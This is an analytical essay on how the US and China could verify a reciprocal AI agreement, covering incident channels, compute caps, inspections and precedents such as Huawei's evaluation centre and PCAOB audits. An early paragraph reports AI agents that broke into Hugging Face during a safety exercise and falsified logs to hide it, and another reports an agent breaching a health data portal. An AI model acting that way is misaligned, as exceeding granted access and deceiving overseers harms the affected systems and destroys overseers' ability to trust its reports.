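# Overseeing AI built under a rival political system: when a reciprocal agreement can be trusted

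## What each government would promise, and who would check

In a reciprocal agreement on artificial intelligence, two governments each restrain their own AI firms, or open them to outside scrutiny, because the other does the same. In practice these are the governments of the United States and China, whose firms build most of the world's leading models. Neither can make law for the other's firms; an American subpoena, for example, has no force in Hangzhou. Each government therefore has to negotiate with the other for anything it wants from that country's industry, usually by conceding something similar at home.

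The firms build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build it in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among their nearest Chinese rivals. All of them depend on compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models run on. They use compute for training and inference. Training builds or improves a model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its output gets better. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests.

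Engineers measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²), or about 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next, and the building looks the same from the outside.

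A government has reason to care about models it does not govern because their effects, including accidents, cross borders. Many current systems are agents that carry out tasks on their own with access to software and the internet. The American state broadcaster VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia does not license OpenAI and could not have inspected it beforehand.

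Other effects are deliberate. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Armed forces also buy from the same industry or learn from it.

Without an agreement, a government can still try to limit the computing power available to its rival's firms. Washington licenses the sale of chips to China, the best of which is Nvidia's H200, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese firms that rent computing power in data centres abroad. These controls affect how much computing power Chinese firms have, but they don't let Washington decide or see what the firms do with it.

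### Who does the checking

Verification means checking whether the other side is keeping its promise without relying on its word. Governments can arrange this in broadly three ways, each of which requires trusting a different set of people.

The simplest arrangement is for each state to oversee its own firms and report to the other. If a Chinese firm trained a model that the agreement forbids, Washington would learn of it only if Beijing found out and passed the news on. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing's regulators caught 90 per cent of such breaches and reported half of those. Washington would then hear of 45 per cent. But Beijing would report a smaller share the more useful the forbidden model was to the Chinese state, and none if the state had ordered the work itself. This arrangement can therefore cope with careless or disobedient firms. It offers almost nothing against defection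 by the government, which means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage.

Governments can promise to tell each other about serious AI incidents without letting foreigners into their laboratories, which is probably why they start with this promise. But a government cannot pass on what its own firms have not told it. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require the large AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could they agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

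Under a second arrangement, each state inspects the other's firms directly. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites this way under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The inspecting state no longer relies on the home government to report on its own firms, but the home government still issues the visas and draws up the list of sites. The inspecting state therefore has to trust that the list is complete, because its inspectors will not see undeclared compute, meaning any chips and data centres left off the list.

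To continue the illustration, inspectors who can reach 80 per cent of the relevant sites, and would spot half the breaches there, catch 40 per cent of all breaches, slightly fewer than the 45 per cent above. These inspectors, however, do not depend on the cheating government's candour. A state that cheats on purpose would put the work in a building it had not declared, which would lower their success rate, but not necessarily to zero.

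Inspections could expose secrets. An inspector who measures a missile canister cannot take the missile home, but a trained model is a file that can be copied, and the ideas behind it may fit in a conversation. A firm will reasonably see inspectors from the rival state as competitors, and the country with the better AI has more to lose from their visit. President Trump expressed the leading country's reluctance after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters, citing an American lead of a year or more, according to the CBS News report *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. While that remains US policy, mutual inspection of frontier laboratories is not an option.

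A third possibility is a joint body that inspects both sides, as Brazil and Argentina have had for their nuclear materials since 1991. This is appealing for AI because the body could learn a lot about a site while disclosing very little, perhaps only whether the site complies. Each government then has to trust the staff, some of whom come from the rival country and may take instructions from it. Each also has to examine how the body reaches a finding. If a finding of breach requires both governments' consent, the accused government has a veto and the arrangement amounts to self-reporting. Letting the staff report to both governments without permission removes the veto, but the host country can still delay their access to a site.

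Both governments will keep spying on each other whatever they sign, so the formal agreement matters most for what satellites, intercepted messages and defectors cannot reveal. A government with excellent sources inside the rival's industry might be safer under self-reporting alone than a poorly informed government would be under a joint inspectorate.

### What the promise could be

The possible promises range from a telephone call to giving away one's research. The table below ranks them by how much the leader would lose if it kept its word and the follower did not.

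| Promise | What would count as a breach | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | A government knows of an incident above the agreed threshold and stays silent | The incident itself, if the harm lands on its territory |
| Shared testing methods | A government holds back tests that it agreed to share | What arrives, and little of what is missing |
| Human control of military decisions | A machine launches an operation of the agreed kind without a person's approval | Almost nothing in advance |
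| Cap on training compute | Any firm or agency trains a model with more FLOP than the cap | Chips, buildings and power use; with access, the work the chips are doing |
| Full pause | Anyone trains a more capable model, whatever the scale | The same signs, but faint ones for small projects |
| Open research | A laboratory or ministry keeps a result to itself | Whatever comes out, and nothing else |

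The hard part of defining a promise to send alerts is setting the threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as a hospital closing because an AI system accidentally set off a cyberattack. Triolo's likely trigger is much lower: an agent that gets unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI, and would send anything that touched nuclear command straight to the two leaders. VOA collected all three views, which imply very different numbers of alerts. The line might go unused for a year under Chan's threshold, while it could be busy every week under Triolo's.

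If a government breaches the agreement only by withholding what it knows, it also has an incentive not to find out. The remedy is to make domestic reporting part of the promise, so that failing to look is a breach too. An honest alert may also give away sensitive information, because a government that reports the escape of an unreleased model reveals that the model exists. Triolo thinks how long any channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such information.

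Sharing tests raises a milder version of the same problem. A good method for finding out whether a model can break into a network is partly a method for getting it to do so. Governments can share a lot without sharing such methods, including how long to test a model before release and who approves it. But the recipient can never be sure that it has the tests the other side relies on, or that the other side's firms run them.

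Promising human control of military decisions would concede little, since few generals want to hand a war to a machine. But "control" is a vague word that formally covers both an officer who studies the options for an hour and one who has ten seconds to approve what a screen recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation. He also said that China's armed forces have sought AI precisely in order to decide faster than an adversary can, which is in tension with the promise. Compliance would be hard for a rival to check, because there is no site to visit and nothing to count. An army may be able to go from having a person approve each action to having a person merely watch by changing a software setting, and it could do so on the first day of a war.

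A cap on training compute is a far bigger concession, but it is easier to police because large training runs need many chips and a lot of power in known places. A numerical limit also makes a breach easier to define, though negotiators would still have to decide which compute counts toward it. The agreement would need to close several loopholes. A firm might split one large run into several small ones and combine the results, or start from an existing model and count only the further training. It might also have a big model write the training text for a small one and leave the big model's compute out of the total.

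With a full pause, governments would not have to agree on a numerical limit, but they would have to agree on what the pause covers. They would need to decide whether it includes universities and defence ministries, and whether firms may keep improving their methods on paper while their machines are idle. They would also need to agree on how the pause ends. Otherwise, as the months pass, each side will come to suspect that the other is preparing to restart first.

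Open research comes last because a published result can't be withdrawn, whereas a firm can turn its chips back on if a pause collapses. This ranking is the leader's, however. Open research mostly benefits the follower, for whom the pause is the harder promise because it keeps the follower in second place. Two governments making the same promise may therefore give up very different things, and someone judging an offer should work out what each would lose.

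How much a government gives up by making a promise is also separate from how well anyone can check it. A government would give up little by making the military promise, which is almost impossible to check, and a great deal by accepting the cap, which has the best prospects for verification of anything in the table. Signing a weak promise that nobody can check is usually harmless, but it becomes dangerous if a signatory relies on it and drops some other precaution.

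### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by early December 2026

The two governments had made one written commitment in this field before the current round of diplomacy. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial reported in *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* that the White House included the commitment in its statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it. The promise was narrow, and neither government included a way to check it.

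The 2026 round began in May, when Trump visited Beijing and the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, as a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Sharing an agenda with tariffs gives the AI talks a regular slot in the calendar, but it may also expose them to the next trade dispute.

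Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a text from each government. The White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its main points. China issued a release, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarises. The two texts are almost identical on AI, as the sentences quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) show. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session in November (Washington wrote "by November"). They also announced a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese release adds that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

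That is the entire written commitment, and it has little detail. As Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Without a threshold for when to report an incident, neither side can breach the agreement by staying silent. If an American AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network next week and Washington said nothing, Beijing would be angry, but it could not point to a term that Washington had broken.

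The two texts do differ in vocabulary. The Trump administration prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. Beijing kept writing "AI". Its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", in a statement that Mint quoted in *US-China AI hotline?*. The name makes no substantive difference, but one government announced an agreement that the other politely declined to confirm, and the same thing may have happened two months later over something more important.

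In prepared remarks on 10 November, before the leaders met again, Bessent said the Americans expected to exchange best practices with the Chinese for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times carried the speech in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. The exchange was not yet promised, but the remarks show which item officials thought they could add next. That item is the second-weakest in the table.

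Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and also, as The Straits Times reported, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Read literally, the first version would cover a ship's missile defences, which may have to fire before a sailor can react. The second would cover only the decision to launch a major operation, which would exclude those defences and most of what drones do on a battlefield.

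VOA noted that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement. According to China's account of the meeting, issued by Xinhua and relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This account does not mention armed forces or operations, so it is compatible with Bessent's version but does not confirm it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough.

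Shenzhen is therefore weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than Lima was, although it appears to be broader. An American official would have to rely on a colleague's recollection of a conversation. Most likely, the two presidents did say something of the kind to each other, and neither bureaucracy has yet had to work out what such a commitment would forbid.

On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change of tone from September, when he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply in the two countries. VOA reported that during the same trip Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of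 the technology.

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November session of the dialogue took place. The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump expects to see Xi, as the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty reported in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

Outsiders can check whether officials hold the dialogue, and each government can check that the incident channel exists by calling it. A government can learn whether the other side uses the channel honestly only from incidents that it also detects itself, and those will be a small and unrepresentative sample. Nobody can check the military understanding for now, and the guardrails have no content to check. All of these commitments belong to the first of the three arrangements, in which each state oversees its own firms and tells the other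 what it chooses to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship will allow, according to VOA. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe that it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any talks on cooperation.

### Two proposals that go much further

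Researchers outside government have drafted much more far-reaching agreements. The one written most like a legal text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The paper sets out a treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. People could keep using today's AI applications, but work towards more dangerous ones would stop until it could be done safely.

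The treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ remain legal under monitoring. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty times the cap. The cap therefore acts as a pause, because no firm could legally repeat what the leading firms had done years earlier.

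To make the thresholds enforceable, the treaty requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to sit in a declared facility under monitoring. A limit this low would make it slow to reach the training cap in secret. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves about 40 per cent of that. Sixteen of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and roughly five years to reach the cap. A thousand would reach the cap in a month. Anyone cheating would therefore need either a lot of time or undeclared computing power equal to high hundreds of H100s, which would fit in a modest server room. The section "Counting chips and checking what they are used for" discusses whether inspectors could find such a room.

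The treaty also restricts research, which is its most intrusive part and the one governments would find hardest to accept. Scher and colleagues would outlaw work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban makes sense because better methods would weaken the compute cap. If they halve the compute needed for a given result each year, then after three years 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve what took 8 × 10²⁴ at the start, so the cap is effectively eight times looser even if everyone obeys it. But policing a research ban is very different from counting chips, because the violation may be an idea developed by one person with a laptop and a small allocation of legal compute.

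Scher and colleagues judged that the scheme would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when they wrote, in November 2025, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. They also said that the political will for it did not exist. AI has progressed rapidly in the year since, so at least the scheme's numbers would need to be reviewed.

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its main elements are declaring compute, pausing development, sharing research and then restarting development. The pause and the shared research are the last two promises in the table above. A government could cheat by leaving data centres off its declaration, training in secret during the pause, or withholding the most important research results while sharing plenty of others. The plan also includes an arrangement for destroying compute,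 which affects how either side could respond to such a breach.

Unlike an open-ended halt, Plan A includes a restart. This may make it easier to win support for the pause in both Beijing and Washington, because neither government has to renounce the technology. It also gives the two sides a date, or a set of conditions, to argue over, since both would have to agree that it was time to restart. A government that restarted without the other's agreement would be in breach even if it were right about the science.

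## Whether the other government can bind its firms and itself

Both proposals assume that a government can keep the promises it signs. But a firm may disobey, for instance by splitting up a training run to stay under a cap without the regulator noticing. The government itself may also break the agreement, either in its own facilities or by asking a firm to do the forbidden work quietly.

Disobedience by firms and cheating by the government need separate tests, because a government with enough control to stop its firms from breaking the rules can also order them to break the rules in secret. Evidence that Beijing can force a technology company to comply overnight is therefore reassuring about the first risk but worrying about the second. Someone judging an offer should look for a case in which the government stopped a firm from doing something profitable, then ask who inside the country would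 find out if the government itself cheated and what those people could do about it.

### Beijing's hold over Chinese firms

In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. The share sale would have been the largest in history. Ant apologised to investors and restructured. Few governments could do that to their most valuable private company at such short notice.

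The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has a similar hold over AI products. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing on the US-China AI talks, the CAC's registration system is the main hurdle for generative AI services, and developers of large language models must undergo a security assessment. However, the 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt models that a firm develops but does not offer to the public. Beijing would therefore need new mechanisms to extend its control from what Chinese users see to what laboratories train.

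It isn't clear which agency would run that machinery. The CAC handles content and algorithms, the industry ministry handles technical standards, the planning commission handles data centres, and the security ministries handle cyberattacks. Asia Society finds that none of them has both the skill to evaluate a frontier model and authority over the others. China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Some members test models, but the network itself does not. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks but lacks the rank to direct the bodies that matter, so its officials could sincerely promise an American negotiator something they have no power to deliver.

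Local officials are a further obstacle. They win promotion partly through economic growth, and a successful AI firm brings investment and prestige to a city. Such incentives can lead officials to undermine monitoring. In the Chinese coal city of Linfen, officials and their helpers tampered with six air-quality monitoring stations about a hundred times in 2017 and 2018, and a court later convicted sixteen people. The environment ministry caught them because the stations sent their readings directly to Beijing, where the numbers looked wrong. A compute cap might need similar reporting, such as power meters in data centres that bypass local officials. Firms would probably resist, as Asia Society notes they reportedly did when China's new data agency tried merely to list the data they hold.

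Critics of treaty proposals often point out that China has no independent regulators. This matters much more if the leadership itself decides to cheat than if firms disobey it. China's nuclear safety regulator sits inside a ministry, yet the country's reactors have a good safety record, presumably because the leadership wants them to be safe. But a CAC official who discovered a secret state training run would report it to a party commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

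Chinese law would also help keep the secret. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. The armed forces also have teams, set up in 2018, that look for commercial breakthroughs in cities such as Shenzhen and pass them to military users. A Chinese firm ordered to train a forbidden model would have little chance of resisting the order in court or exposing it in the press.

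### Washington's hold over American firms

The American government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments from firms. In 2023 leading developers promised the Biden administration that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) records that the companies meant these promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later there are no such federal regulations, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump has ruled them out.

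A June 2026 executive order created a classified process for testing whether new models are dangerous in cyberattacks. Developers can choose whether to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has most of the government's expertise in testing models, also depends on voluntary arrangements with developers and cannot block a release.

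On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its four measures: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the findings. The accord contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and which standards they will apply. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the firms' "self-policing".

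The White House added deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each of the six companies is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date also. The accord gives Washington no penalty to impose on a company that misses the auditor deadline. From Beijing's point of view, American firms have made these promises to their own president, who could not guarantee them to anyone else. The promises could still be useful groundwork, because firms that keep auditable records for the accord can also produce them for a reciprocal agreement.

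An American administration can evidently get a model off the market within days, though. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the government restricted foreign access to it under export-control law, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public altogether. The government later lifted the restriction. But export law governs who may receive a technology, and it offers no obvious way to limit how much compute an American firm uses to train a model for American customers. A cap on training compute would probably need a new statute.

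American courts could also limit inspections. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that a federal safety inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry. Congress can authorise inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, but in 2015 the Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running car junkyards. A firm could also argue that the government owes it compensation if an inspector exposes its trade secrets.

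Despite these limits, the United States has admitted foreign inspectors to private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the limits do shape what the inspectors can do. Under the law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention, the government needs only an administrative warrant for a routine visit to a declared plant whose owner objects. For a challenge inspection, in which another country demands to see a site it suspects, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The president may also refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. If an AI agreement followed this model and China suspected an undeclared data centre in Texas, an inspection would need approval from the White House and then a warrant from a judge.

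The next president may also abandon an American promise. In October 2023 Biden ordered firms to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The AI talks that the two countries began in Geneva in 2024 also lapsed in that transition. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, since diplomats and White House aides ran the talks and no agency with technical capacity had a stake in them. Formal treaties last longer on average, but they need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a president can still withdraw from them, as Trump did from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. An American promise would probably last longest if Congress also wrote it into domestic law, because a new president could not simply revoke that law.

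The United States could also defect in secret through its firms. From October 2001, telephone companies helped the National Security Agency intercept Americans' communications without the legally required warrants. A free press did expose the programme, but only after four years, when *The New York Times* reported it in December 2005. A government that trained a forbidden model would not need to keep it secret for that long.

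### Whether democracies make better promises

The best-known argument that democratic governments are easier to believe comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which concerns threats made in a crisis. Suppose a leader would lose 5 units by conceding and 8 by fighting. The leader will concede, and the rival knows it. But if the leader has threatened war in public, and voters would punish a climbdown with a further loss of 4, conceding now means losing 9. The leader loses less by fighting, so the rival should take the threat seriously. Political scientists call the extra 4 an audience cost. Fearon thought it plausible that democratic leaders face higher audience costs than dictators, which would make their commitments more credible. The same logic should apply to a leader who signs an agreement in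 public and then breaks it.

Jessica Weeks replied in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many dictators also have an audience. A politburo or a junta can remove a leader who embarrasses the country, as long as its members can coordinate and have a reason to. Foreigners must also see that this could happen, or it won't make the leader's threats more convincing. Weeks examined how often the targets of military threats and attacks responded in kind, reasoning that they would do so less often if they believed the other side was resolved. Targets responded in kind to single-party states about as often as to democracies, and more often to personal dictatorships, in which the elite depends on the leader.

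Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser later cast further doubt on the democratic advantage in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). They looked only at explicit demands backed by threats of force and found that democracies' demands were no more successful than those of other states.

On Weeks's argument, the credibility of China's promises depends largely on what kind of autocracy it now is. In the 1990s and 2000s, China had term limits and a collective leadership, and fitted the single-party category well. Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has since purged senior officers and officials. Asia Society describes him balancing the portfolios of senior leaders so that no single chain of command runs AI policy. People who owe their positions to Xi and watch one another are badly placed to punish him for breaking a promise to Washington. China has moved towards the type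 of regime Weeks found least credible, though perhaps not all the way.

American audience costs may not help much either, because they depend on voters wanting the promise kept. Trump campaigned against the nuclear deal with Iran before withdrawing from it in 2018, and his supporters saw the withdrawal as a promise fulfilled. An agreement that holds back American AI to reassure China could easily become unpopular, and a president might then gain votes by publicly abandoning it.

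Secret cheating raises a different problem, since nobody can punish a breach that they don't know about. The expected penalty for cheating is the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty if exposed. Suppose that exposure would bring either leader a penalty of 10, and cheating a benefit of 5. If journalists, legislators and disgruntled engineers give an American scheme a 70 per cent chance of coming to light, the expected penalty is 7, and the president is better off complying. If a Chinese scheme has a 20 per cent chance, the expected penalty is 2, and China's leader is better off cheating. Both leaders face the same penalty if exposed, so even if Weeks is entirely right about audience costs, Washington would have more reason to worry than Beijing. The Soviet Union, for example, hid an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned it.

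China's AI industry is easier to observe than its government. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all of the industry's models are open source, so anyone can download and examine them, whereas the leading American laboratories keep theirs closed. But these downloads show only what Chinese firms have chosen to release, which would not include a secret military model.

Regime type may also make each government suspect the other's motives. In *What explains increasing risk of military conflict between the US and the PRC?* (2026), Fearon argues that autocrats see powerful democracies as a threat because democracies generally prefer other countries to become democratic. In his view, an American government can't credibly promise not to support an uprising in a dictatorship, and Beijing can't credibly promise to respect Taiwan's autonomy after taking formal sovereignty over it. This suggests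 that Beijing would worry about more than trade secrets in an AI agreement, because the firms that American inspectors would visit also build the censorship and surveillance tools that help keep the Communist Party in power.

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the problem by not asking for binding promises. Each side would share what it knows about testing and reducing risks, and then do what it thinks best. They see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model, because each country already wanted to keep humans in control of those weapons. But this approach doesn't help when a government would rather not restrain itself, and those cases are the main reason to want a reciprocal agreement.

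### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain spent a decade inspecting the products of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Huawei had been a major supplier to BT, the former state telephone monopoly, since 2005, and officials feared that Beijing could use the equipment to spy on British networks or shut them down. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where security-cleared British staff examined Huawei's hardware and source code, the human-readable form of its software.

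Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that the company was in effect policing itself. The government left the centre with Huawei, but in 2014 it added an oversight board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ also gained a leading role in senior appointments, and outside auditors checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

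In its first years the board was satisfied. In July 2018 it reported that it could give only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the risks. One reason was that the centre could not confirm that the software running in British networks, such as BT's, came from the code it had read. Engineers turn source code into machine instructions in a process called a build, and an inspector who repeats the build should get the same result. Huawei's process was so untidy that the centre couldn't reproduce its builds reliably.

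The findings in the 2019 report were worse. The board saw no material progress on the earlier problems and found basic engineering faults. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, some of them old and with known weaknesses. British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had planted the defects, but an attacker can use an accidental defect as easily as a deliberate one, and there were so many that a deliberate one would have been hard to pick out.

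The government still decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G mobile networks. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components and that they could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Many Conservative members of parliament had wanted Huawei out regardless of what the centre found.

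The centre did well at inspection. It had extraordinary access for a decade and found real faults that Huawei would not have publicised. It could report on the products it examined, but it could not know what Beijing might order Huawei to do in a crisis or what the next generation of equipment would contain. For an AI agreement, the equivalent of the build problem is showing that the firm runs the same model that the inspector tests.

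### American inspection of Chinese auditors

The United States got its audit inspectors into China by making a threat. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever those firms are. The board works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China kept it out. Compliance Week reported that executives faced long prison terms under Chinese law for sharing audit documents with foreign regulators, and that a 2013 agreement seemed to produce only limited access.

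In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would stop US trading in the affected companies' shares if Chinese authorities blocked inspections for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years. More than 200 Chinese companies were at risk. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies*, the PCAOB could in principle make a finding against the whole jurisdiction even if regulators had blocked access to only one auditor, provided the policy behind the refusal applied to all auditors there.

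Beijing signed an access agreement in August 2022. The PCAOB (2022) had set three conditions: its inspectors had to be free to choose the firms and audits themselves, see the papers with nothing removed, and interview anyone involved. The same conditions would serve an AI inspectorate just as well. The PCAOB then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong over nine weeks. They deliberately picked audits of the kind Beijing had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises. In December the board announced that it had received everything it asked for, and the threat of delisting receded.

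The two sides described the arrangement differently. The PCAOB insisted that it had chosen its targets without consultation or input from Chinese authorities. China's securities regulator said, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, that the two sides had drawn up the inspection plans after thorough communication and coordination. Both governments had domestic reasons for their wording, and Chinese officials may have arranged the logistics of visits whose targets the Americans had chosen. The PCAOB was also judging its own success, and a finding of failure would have brought much of the Chinese stock traded in New York closer to a trading ban.

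The results suggest that the inspectors had real access. The PCAOB announced in 2023 that they had found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen, in mainland China, and in three of the four they reviewed at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The rate for all the firms that the PCAOB inspected in the 2022 cycle was 40 per cent, and 26 per cent for the Big Four American firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*.

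If the true failure rate were 40 per cent, seven failures in eight audits would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times. But that calculation assumes the audits were chosen at random, and the inspectors deliberately chose difficult ones. They also inspected only four audits by KPMG Huazhen, which led the audits of 30 listed companies and contributed to 77 others. The PCAOB's inspection report (2023) warns against comparing firms. Similar failure rates are common in countries that the board inspects for the first time.

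In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms, including PwC's Hong Kong and mainland businesses, and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. Its largest previous fine for a China-based firm was $50,000. Inspectors had learned from their 2022 visit that more than 1,000 people at PwC Hong Kong had shared answers to internal training tests. The third firm, Shandong Haoxin, had not yet been hired by a software company when it told the company it was ready to approve three years of accounts. Williams (2023), in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*, credited both sets of cases to the new access. By then the board had inspected the firms that audited 99 per cent of the market value of US-listed companies with auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong.

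This record is a reason to expect less of the outside auditors that American AI firms are due to hire by the end of December. KPMG and PwC are among the best-known auditors, and their clients had for years paid them to be independent, yet the problems came out only after someone inspected the auditors themselves.

In July 2025 the chairmen of two US congressional committees complained in a letter (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025) that the agreement let Beijing control access and withhold some categories of information. They also argued that Chinese law treats military ties, state ownership and party influence as national secrets. If they are right, an inspector could confirm that a company's revenue is genuine without learning who controls the company.

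In February 2026 Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that new PCAOB members would examine how to tell whether there was "robust access by competent auditors operating by our rules". *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance on audit deal* (Roland, 2026) described suspicions that China was gaming the agreement.

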